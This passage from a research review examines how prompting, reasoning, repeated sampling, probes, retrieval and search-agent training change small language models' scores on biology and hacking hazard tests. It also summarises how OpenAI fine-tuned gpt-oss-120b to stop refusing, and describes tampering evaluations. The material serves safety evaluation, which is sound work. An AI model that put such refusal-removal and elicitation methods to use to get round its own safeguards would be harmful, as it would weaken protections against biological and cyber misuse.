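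Large models do fall short in this way. In the same experiment, GPT-5's score on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% with a little more. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3 32B to study how reasoning could help with single facts. They first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The repeated sentence contained no useful information, so the gain must have come largely from the extra computation. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

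Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had written down while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the improvement. Writing down related facts apparently makes it easier for the model to recall the right one.

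These findings weaken the idea that reasoning helps only with multi-step problems. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although only about a tenth of the questions needed several steps. They also found that the weakest of their three models gained the most relative to its starting score. This pattern may not extend to small models, because the weakest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 8B gained nothing on the same kind of question.

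The likely explanation is that reasoning can retrieve only facts that the model has stored, and small models have stored fewer of them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the text that preceded it in the article. In models trained to reason, such as GPT-5, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that failed the storage test.

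Gemma 3 1B failed the storage test on 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed it on 23%. Most of the smallest model's wrong answers came from missing knowledge, which reasoning cannot supply. As model size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, a larger share of errors came from facts that the model had stored but could not recall. The Gemma models reasoned only because they were prompted to, so the 40% to 65% recovery rate does not apply to them.

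Reasoning may help more on WMDP than on these tests. Small models already answer more than half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so they probably know much of the relevant science but may not recall all of it immediately. Reasoning probably helps even more on VCT, which tests reasoning as well as recall. If a model had to answer immediately, a low VCT score is not reliable evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

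Even models that reason by default may not reason well about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to questions for gpt-oss-20b, one such model, raised recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two trivia tests but did not help on mathematics. The gain is small, but an evaluator can get it with almost no effort.

### When reasoning lowers the score

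Sprague and colleagues found several large drops in small models' scores with chain-of-thought prompting. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.9% to 68.5% on a test of common sense. Qwen2 7B fell from 58.4% to 50.6% on a set of law-school logic questions, and from 69.9% to 46.2% on a test of free-text answers, where it was prompted to plan its reply before writing. These drops are among the worst of nearly 300 comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates them. They are still a good reason to run a test with and without chain-of-thought and keep the higher score.

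Reasoning can hurt accuracy by introducing false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with a search engine to check the intermediate facts in each chain of thought. When the reasoning contained an invented fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. Hard questions might produce both kinds of error, so this correlation alone does not prove that the invented facts caused the wrong answers.

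Longer reasoning can reinforce a wrong guess. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-20b first suggested that something happened "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended up fairly confident in the date, which was wrong. They also made several small models reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped, up to 12 times. Accuracy rose and fell without a consistent trend. Evaluators should therefore switch reasoning on, but not expect much from lengthening it on recall questions.

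A limit on response length can lower a model's score far more than bad reasoning does. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports trials of Qwen3.5 9B, a reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. With a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and never gave an answer. With 8,192 tokens, it answered 59% of the time. These trials covered only four to eight questions at each limit, but the pattern is clear, and the model's documentation recommends a limit of 32,768 tokens.

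An evaluator who counted missing answers as wrong would have given this model a score of zero. Dropping the unanswered questions would leave an unfair sample, because the model finishes some questions sooner than others. The remedy is to raise the limit until nearly every response finishes, and to report the share that finished.

### Counting many answers to one question

Once an evaluator has drawn many answers to each question, pass@k, majority vote and best-of-n can turn them into very different scores.

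Pass@k is the most generous because it counts a question as solved if any of the *k* answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has *p* = 1/4, so its pass@k is 1 − 0.75ᵏ. On a VCT question with four statements, a blind guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being correct, so pass@k is 1 − (14/15)ᵏ.

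| Answers drawn (*k*) | Pure guessing, four-option question | Pure guessing, VCT question with four statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 44% | 13% |
| 4 | 68% | 24% |
| 8 | 90% | 42% |
| 16 | 99% | 67% |

A pass@8 of 90% on WMDP is therefore no evidence that the model knows any of the answers. Pass@8 can also rank a less knowledgeable model above a more knowledgeable one. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and always repeats the same wrong choice on the rest. Its pass@8 is 80%, lower than the 90% expected from a model that knows nothing and guesses at random each time.

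Pass@k is more useful when a lucky guess is very unlikely, as when the answer is a working computer program or an obscure name. It can then distinguish models that have the same average score. Suppose one model has a 3% chance of solving each question, while another always solves the same 3% of questions and never solves the others. Both score 3% on a single attempt, but the first has a pass@10 of 26% and the second stays at 3%.

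Evaluators usually draw more than *k* answers and estimate pass@k from all of them. If *c* out of *n* answers are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one correct answer out of ten, this gives a pass@5 of 50%, because half of all possible sets of five contain the correct one. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the simpler formula would give 41%, which is too low on average.

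A majority vote uses the same answers but doesn't require knowing which are correct. As the number of answers grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Voting over many answers therefore succeeds only if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer, though its probability can be below 50%.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 35% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and each of the two other options 10% of the time. In a vote over *n* answers, the common wrong answer leads the right one by 0.10*n* on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.89√*n*. The vote is right about 29% of the time with 25 answers, about 18% with 64, and almost never with 1,000.

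Suppose the model still gives the right answer 35% of the time, but splits the rest almost evenly among three wrong answers, at 25%, 20% and 20%. Voting over enough answers will then be right nearly every time. Accuracy on single answers would be 35% in both cases, and pass@8 would be 97% in both, since pass@8 depends only on how often the model is right.

Best-of-n is harder to predict because its result depends on the selector. If the selector always picks a correct answer when the samples include one, best-of-n equals pass@k with *k* = *n*. If it picks at random, best-of-n equals the accuracy of a single answer, and if it tends to pick a common mistake, the score is lower still.

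### A voting study on hard science questions

Bahuguna measured how often voting helps and harms small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPQA tests science rather than hazardous capabilities, but its questions are difficult and have four plausible options. The study used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, neither of which was trained to reason at length. Both wrote out a chain of thought before each answer, and Bahuguna drew 64 answers per question from each model with a single prompt.

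| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 answers | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Share of questions where voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% interval for that share | 49.5–63.6% | 59.1–71.7% |

Voting made each model less likely to be right on most questions, but average accuracy rose a little because the gains on other questions were larger than the losses. The largest losses on a single question were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

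Qwen's error rate helps explain the high share of harmed questions. After voting, it was wrong on about 63% of the questions. When the model's most common answer is wrong but it sometimes answers correctly, voting removes those occasional successes, and the study counts any drop in accuracy as harm. Voting will therefore harm a model on most questions if its most common answer is usually wrong, unless it never gets those questions right.

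Bahuguna explored 47 of the questions first, then predicted that voting would harm at least a third of the other 151. Voting harmed 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 was 31.8% both before and after voting, so its overall gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. Llama's average on the 151 rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its single answers were no better than guessing.

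Biology is the subject closest to the hazard tests, and voting harmed a smaller share of questions there than in chemistry or physics. However, GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, of which voting harmed 7 for Qwen (37%) and 8 for Llama (42%). The 95% Wilson intervals are about 19% to 59% for Qwen and 23% to 64% for Llama, so voting might harm anywhere from a small minority to a clear majority of such questions.

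Bahuguna estimates that knowing exactly how many answers to include in the vote on each question would raise accuracy by 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, compared with a single answer. Two practical rules, based on how far the answers agreed and on how uncertain the model was while writing, barely improved on ordinary voting.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers was a poor sign of knowledge, since a small model may repeat the same mistake. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its answers were more divided.

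Voting helps even less on questions about single facts. Zhao and colleagues took majority votes over up to 15 answers and found little or no gain in accuracy for most models. Qwen3 8B gave fewer wrong answers after voting, but 97% of the wrong answers that voting removed on SimpleQA became "I don't know" rather than the correct answer.

Voting still belongs in an evaluation, because it shows what someone with no relevant expertise could get from a model by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. But a model can score low after voting even when a minority of its attempts were correct.

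### Facts that models rarely or never generate

Even many attempts may not bring out everything a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and who wrote particular books. The models gave 1,000 short answers to each question, and another language model marked them.

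They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state while it processes a question and a proposed answer, to estimate whether the answer is correct. To measure knowledge of a fact, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores could come from the probe or from the model's visible outputs, such as the probability it gives to each answer.

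In one question, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Voting over repeated samples would therefore almost certainly have returned BMW. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The answer probabilities ranked the correct answer first in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

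Across all the questions, the probe detected an average of 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best output-based measure. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so small models vary a lot in how much of their knowledge they fail to express.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. On about 7% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. By the 3/*n* rule, a thousand failures mean that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. Someone relying on sampling would reasonably conclude that the model didn't know these facts.

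It is debatable whether the model knows these facts in a useful sense. Someone must first give the probe the correct answer, so a user can't extract a fact just because the probe would identify it. The probe may also respond partly to how well an answer fits the question. But the result shows that repeated sampling with one prompt doesn't search a model's knowledge thoroughly, and other methods may find more.

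In *Thinking to Recall*, turning on reasoning nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly at least once in a large number of attempts. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from fewer answers with reasoning than from many without it. The comparison has the advantage of using the same parameters with and without reasoning, but Qwen3 32B is not a small model.

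### Choosing the right answer

In *Inside-Out*, accuracy also depends heavily on which of the 1,000 answers is chosen. The table gives average accuracy over the three small models for each selection method.

| How the final answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the 1,000 answers at random | 13.3% |
| The model's default answer, without random sampling | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
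| The answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The answer the probe rated highest | 23.7% |
| A perfect selector | 44.3% |

A perfect selector would have added 23 points, more than doubling the default accuracy. Majority voting added less than 1 point and the probe added 2.5. Some of the 44.3% will also be luck, since a thousand different guesses at a record label may well include the right one. The 44.3% therefore overstates both what the model knows and how much help most users could get from it.

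A model's confidence in its answers is little help in choosing among repeated samples. Bahuguna examined the probability Qwen2.5 7B gave to its chosen letter after reasoning. Even when an answer differed from the model's most common one, the model typically favoured it over the next option by odds of more than 700 million to one. Among answers to the same question, confidence was not detectably higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The reasoning seems to have settled the choice, right or wrong, before the model wrote the letter.

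Using another model as a judge can help, but if the judge is poor, generating more answers can make the results worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed this in a simplified mathematical model. If the judge's standard is close to the truth, the error keeps falling as the number of answers *k* grows, and with a perfect judge it falls in proportion to 1/*k*². If the standard is far enough from the truth, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge rates highly. The paper also found an optimal number of answers in experiments on school mathematics with Llama 3 8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

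Even strong models have trouble choosing from large pools of solutions. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate up to 30 solutions to each olympiad problem. They took a majority vote before asking the model to choose the best solution, because they expected it to struggle with so many. They couldn't vote on programming problems, because two correct programs may look completely different. The same difficulty would arise with written laboratory plans.

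The benefit of a selector also differs from model to model. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, measured the gain from best-of-n on mathematics and programming in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used four statistics of the sampled answers, such as how much agreement varied between questions, to predict which models would gain most, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.90. An earlier version of their method, with 18 statistics, could not predict the gain from majority voting at all. An evaluator therefore can't infer one kind of gain from the other.

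A person who uses the model faces the same problem. Suppose 3% of a model's answers to some question are correct, and the user accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the user would accept 27 correct and 97 incorrect ones, so only 22% of the accepted answers would be correct. Drawing 10,000 answers would give the user more of both, but the share that is correct would stay the same. That share would rise to 74% if the user accepted only 1% of incorrect answers.

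Pass@k is a fair estimate of what a user could achieve when answers are easy to check. For example, a user who asks for code that exploits a weakness in a test program can run it and see whether it works. Laboratory advice is much harder to check, because the user may need to run an experiment for each candidate answer. If one of ten candidates is correct and each check takes a week, finding it takes five and a half weeks on average. A failed experiment may also be due to the user's technique rather than the advice.

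Best-of-n helps only people who can recognise the right answer or test for it, and novices may be able to do neither. For biology and chemistry, single-answer and majority-vote accuracy are closer to what a novice would get, while pass@k on open questions is closer to what an expert could get. However, an expert who can reliably tell good advice from bad may also need less help from a small model.

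## Search, retrieval and other tools

A document or a search tool can supply facts that the model never learned, which better prompts and longer reasoning can't do. Adding either one turns a closed-book test of what the model's parameters store into an open-book test of what the model can do with a text.

The effect of a search tool on the score depends on how often the search succeeds. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds a passage containing the answer. Let *u* be the chance that the model answers correctly with such a passage, and *c* the chance that it answers correctly when the search returns only unhelpful text. The expected score is

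score = *r* × *u* + (1 − *r*) × *c*.

Suppose a model scores 30% without search, 90% with the right passage and 20% with unhelpful text, which distracts it. If the search finds the right passage half the time, the model scores 55%. If the search finds it one time in ten, the model scores 27%, which is lower than without search.

Small models store fewer facts than large ones, so they should gain the most from retrieving a good passage. Most of the evidence supports this.

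### Giving the model the answer text

O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtered models are useful for testing this because their training data contained almost none of the specialist literature. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested each model with and without the abstracts.

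O'Brien and colleagues plotted the scores but did not print the values. In a blog post about the work, they describe the filtered model as close to random guessing without the abstracts and close to the unfiltered model with them. They suggest that the small remaining gap exists because a model does best when it can combine a text with its own knowledge.

The models trained with circuit breaking often failed open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer. But after further fine-tuning, every model did well on them.

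The experiment shows that models trained on data with biology texts removed could still answer questions using a biology abstract. It is weaker evidence about what a user could achieve, because the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The researchers also supplied the right abstract every time, so *r* was 1. A real user would have to find the paper first, and might need to combine several papers that disagree.

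Two other studies compared models of different sizes. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models, on general-knowledge questions. Every version improved greatly when given a passage containing the answer, and the smaller versions improved more. Even with a passage, the models were more accurate when the answer had also appeared in their training data, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of the remaining gap.

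*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) used 250 questions about fusion physics. Gemma 4, one of the smaller models in the study, scored 34.7 closed-book and 48.5 or 49.4 with evidence from two different search systems. GPT-5.4, a much stronger commercial model, scored 63.2 closed-book and 63.9 or 64.5 with the same systems. Search cut the gap between the two models by about half, but Gemma 4 with search still scored well below GPT-5.4 without it.

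### When retrieved text doesn't help

The main evidence against the idea that small models benefit from retrieval is *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, giving them passages from a collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy, split by whether it had answered the question correctly without a passage.

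| Text in the prompt | Questions it had missed | Questions it had got right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary search results | 8.0% | 48.8% |
| A passage containing the answer | 14.6% | 58.4% |

The model had missed 81.5% of the questions. Overall, ordinary search results lowered its score by about 3 points, and passages containing the answer raised it by about 4. Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for models of this size is using a text rather than finding one.

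That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the open-book results for O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the way Pandey chose the passages may explain much of the difference. A passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, so if a question asked where a treaty was signed and the answer was Paris, a passage that mentioned Paris would qualify even if it never mentioned the treaty. Pandey found a matching passage for 76% of the questions in a collection that covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so many of the passages were probably unrelated to the questions.

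The marking was also strict. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The 7B model declined to answer or hedged in roughly a quarter of its failures, which is reasonable if the passage doesn't settle the question.

The finding that unhelpful text lowers scores is more convincing. On a set of 200 questions, Qwen2.5 3B scored 19.5% with no passages and 12.0% when told to answer from the search results. When told it could rely on its own knowledge instead, it scored 12.5%. The better of Pandey's two main search systems returned the answer's words in its top five results for only 16% of questions, so *r* was low and the models were mostly given irrelevant text. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) likewise found that long, noisy contexts hurt small models more than large ones. With suitable retrieval, however, small models came close to larger ones on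 questions that needed cited answers.

Adding a poor search tool can therefore cause under-elicitation. An evaluator can detect this by running the test with and without the tool and by checking how often the search returned a passage that answers the question.

The scoring method can also determine which models seem to gain most from retrieval. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them five passages per question from a collection of web text. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for the smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more for the larger ones. One likely reason is that a passage on the right topic can also raise the probability of the wrong options, and small models are worse at telling the correct option from the wrong ones.

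Singh and colleagues also had some of the models search text from their own training data, which produced 72% to 92% of the gain from searching new text. A higher score with retrieval therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the information, since the retrieved passage may have helped it use something it had already seen.

### Small models trained to search

In the studies above, a person or a separate program chose the passages the model received. A search agent instead writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models as search agents on 16 million biomedical abstracts. A typical question is which gene is mutated in sickle cell anaemia. The model gets no answer options, and its reply must match the reference answer or a listed synonym.

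The researchers trained the agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Set-up | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no search | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Written reasoning, no search | 20.3 | 29.7 |
| Retrieved abstracts in the prompt | 32.0 | 36.5 |
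| Search during reasoning, no special training | 30.8 | 36.5 |
| Search agent after training | 41.6 | 51.0 |

Search helped far more than written reasoning, as expected for questions about single facts. Retrieved abstracts raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points and the larger model's by 9, so the smaller model with abstracts did better than the larger one without them. After training, the two models were still 9 points apart, compared with 11 when they answered immediately. *PaperSearchQA* attributes the larger model's remaining lead to stored knowledge rather than better searching.

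An evaluator who gave these models a search tool without training them to use it would have underestimated them by 11 and 14.5 points. The training took about 30 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, which evaluators and many users could easily afford.

Some of the gain may come from learning the expected form of the answers, because the training and test questions came from the same source. On a separate set of questions written by people, training raised the smaller model's score only from 30.0% with plain retrieval to 35.5%.

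The questions also made searching easier than it would be in practice, because many of them used terms from the abstracts that someone new to the field often wouldn't know. A language model wrote the questions from the abstracts, and another step reworded about half of them to avoid those terms. A trained agent scored 57.2% on questions with the original wording and 44.9% on the reworded ones.

Small models can also have trouble controlling a search. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes models of about 3 billion parameters that worked out that the answer was in another section of a paper but repeated the same search. Others kept searching after they had found enough evidence. With training, a 3-billion-parameter agent matched a 32-billion-parameter model on a measure that combines performance with efficiency. This suggests that training can fix some of small agents' failures, although it doesn't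 mean the agent was as accurate as the larger model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The largest published attempt to combine tools with training on a hazard test used a model well above the small range. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how capable a determined attacker could make them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They tested gpt-oss-120b but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

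The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused requests. They also trained the model on relevant biology tasks with a web browser, and on hacking exercises with a command line and a browser.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to browsing. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the experts' 20%. The trained model remained below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had prepared extra training data for that skill.

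The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, including VCT, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

That lead probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open models the same training. If they had, the lead might have been smaller, or there might have been none.

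Browsing did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking performance. After training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. None of the other methods tested, including training on successful examples and choosing among several possible next steps, added more than four points. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early, rather than from missing information that a browser could have supplied. Tools had earlier greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer-overflow exercises, but those tools let the model run and inspect code, whereas a browser only supplies text.

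OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and the results contributed to its decision to release the models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reasoning, which is that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. They also thought even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

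The study's method is more useful to evaluators of small models than its numbers, because the results for gpt-oss-120b don't show how much a smaller model would gain from browsing. A 3-billion-parameter model might gain more because it stores less knowledge, or less because it handles tools badly.

### Agents that operate biological software

Some tests require more than finding and reading a text. An agent may have to choose a scientific program, prepare its input, run it and interpret the output. Two studies from 2026 measured this ability, but neither included a small model.

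Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, three of them open-weight, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In the first part, the models had to choose which biological program suited a given task. Six of the seven were right more than 80% of the time on general questions, with 53 programs to choose from and web search available. All of them did worse when the question described a specific design problem. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones on the general questions and refused much less often.

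In the second part, agents had to run two protein-modelling programs. Most succeeded at least sometimes, but few did so reliably. Failures often came from mishandled data or from mistakes in working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the prompt, to imitate a more expert user, did not consistently help. Web search made almost no difference, because the programs' own files already contained the information the agents needed.

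In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models three laboratory-related design and programming tasks. In one, the model wrote code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid to join pieces of DNA, a standard laboratory procedure. Biologists with programming experience, working without AI, averaged 20% of the available marks. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, earned 57% and 73%.

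Liu and colleagues warn that their results may understate the biologists' ability, because the biologists had to solve every task by writing code. An expert would normally do some of the tasks by hand or with dedicated software.

In a follow-up on a real robot, a person loaded the code that OpenAI's o4-mini had written and sent any error messages back to the model. The model usually fixed each error at the first attempt, and all three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. This was a better success rate than in the simulated test, where the model had a program for checking its code but didn't always use it properly. For good elicitation, evaluators therefore have to make sure that a model uses the tools it is given, for example by returning error messages automatically.

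Small models may do much worse on tasks with many steps, because mistakes accumulate. If an agent needs 20 steps and can't correct an error, a 99% success rate per step gives an 82% chance of finishing. At 95% per step the chance is 36%, and at 90% it is 12%. Glazunov and Brand suspected that accumulating errors held back smaller models on their hacking exercises. A modest improvement in reliability, from training or from error messages, could therefore raise a small model's score sharply, so a low score from an untrained small agent is poor evidence of how a trained one would do.

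### What an open-book score measures

One view is that open-book tests are the realistic ones, because people who want to misuse a model can already use a search engine, and connecting one to an open-weight model is routine. On this view, a low closed-book score offers little reassurance, since the user can supply whatever the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, data filtering, and recommend combining it with other safeguards.

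The opposing view is that a search engine helps people whether or not they have a model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point in the same paper, noting that when harmful information is easy to search for, the model probably adds little. If a person can find an abstract and read the answer in it, a model that reads out the same answer has saved some time but hasn't provided a new capability. What counts is the added benefit:

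benefit = result of people with search and the model − result of people with search alone.

A model's score with search doesn't measure how much the model would help novices who can already search. Suppose a model with search completes 80% of a set of tasks and novices with search complete 60%. Novices who have both might complete 85%, because the model completes most of the tasks for them, or 62%, because they can't tell when it is wrong. The model would add 25 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, although its own score is 80% in both.

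A randomised comparison would settle the dispute for a given model if all participants had search and only half had the model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a laboratory trial of this kind, using models from mid-2025, in which the effect was smaller than many experts had predicted. Testing a small model would require a third group with search and a larger model that is already available, since the small model adds little risk if the larger one helps just as much.

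Such trials are expensive, but an evaluator can learn something more cheaply by giving the same questions to novices and to the model, both with the same search engine. If the novices do about as well as the model, the model is unlikely to add much on those questions. If they do far worse, the model might add something, and a full trial is more worthwhile.

The answer will probably differ between tasks. A model probably adds little on O'Brien and colleagues' open-book questions, which were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Any benefit would have to come from finding the abstract, which the experiment didn't test. On the robot task in *ABC-Bench*, by contrast, trained biologists who had up to five hours and no AI did much worse than the models, so the objection that people could do the work themselves is weaker, even allowing for the unfamiliar way the biologists had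 to work.

The best evidence on small models comes from questions about single facts, where the case for discounting an open-book score is strongest. Much less is known about how small models perform on long tasks with specialist software, where a capable model could add more. A low closed-book score, or a low score with an untrained search agent, does not show that a small model would add little on those tasks.

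## What developers test and what users obtain

Changing the prompt, the amount of reasoning allowed, the number of attempts or the tools can move a model's score by anywhere from a point or two to tens of points. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which of these methods it used, and many evaluators report little about them.

### What developers of open models report

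In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They argue that most existing practice was developed around closed models and misses risks that come with open weights, and they propose a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches. Only one of the 37 families fulfilled the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none. This finding does not show whether any of the models is dangerous or how far better testing would raise their scores.

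In an earlier survey, published in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked for tampering evaluations, which test what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned or otherwise modified it. They took the ten organisations whose 2025 models had the most downloads by October of that year, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had any tampering evaluations. The documentation for the other nine families, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-4, Granite 3.3 and LLaDA 8B, didn't mention them. Several of the ten families include small models. Qwen3, for example, has models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

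Six of the ten developers did describe choosing training data with safety in mind, some in a sentence and one in a full section. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run tests without writing about them. They also didn't count ordinary hazard tests such as WMDP, so their survey can't show how many small models were released without any hazard test. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

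Testing a model only as released misses much of what its users can do with it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), standard tests that only send inputs and read outputs give at most a lower bound on an open model's worst-case behaviour, because the developer is in effect releasing every variant that others will make from it. Casper and colleagues add that even an attack needing thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are less sure how hard it would be to get the training data. Wallace and colleagues gave the same reason for fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release, since earlier evaluations of open models had studied only the released version.

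OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025), an independent evaluation organisation, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six. In one recommendation, METR asked for further checks on a test about laboratory protocols, the only one of four biology tests on which the model had stayed below the baseline. A mistake in that test could have changed the conclusion. Outside review is useful because reviewers can examine the elicitation, which readers can't see from the final score.

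Reporting by the largest companies was uneven in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven of them had published by that July.

| Company | Repeated attempts and tools | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass@30 on hacking exercises, pass@5 on a long virology test, various tools | Version without safety mitigations |
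| OpenAI | Pass@12 on hacking exercises, majority vote over 32 answers on multiple-choice biology, various tools | Version without safety mitigations |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported fine-tuning a model on the subject of a test, although OpenAI did so for gpt-oss a month later. Even the two companies that reported the most detail published figures that can't be compared directly. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt would score 46% under pass@12 and 79% under pass@30.

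The table is more than a year old, and practice has since changed. Meta's report on its Code World Model, for example, described its system prompts, token limits and refusal counts.

### Reading one report closely

Beam, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, comes with one of the more detailed accounts of hazard testing for an open-weight model. Beam is large, with 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. But Reflection AI ran the kinds of test that developers of small models also use, and the report gives enough detail to judge which conclusions each result supports.

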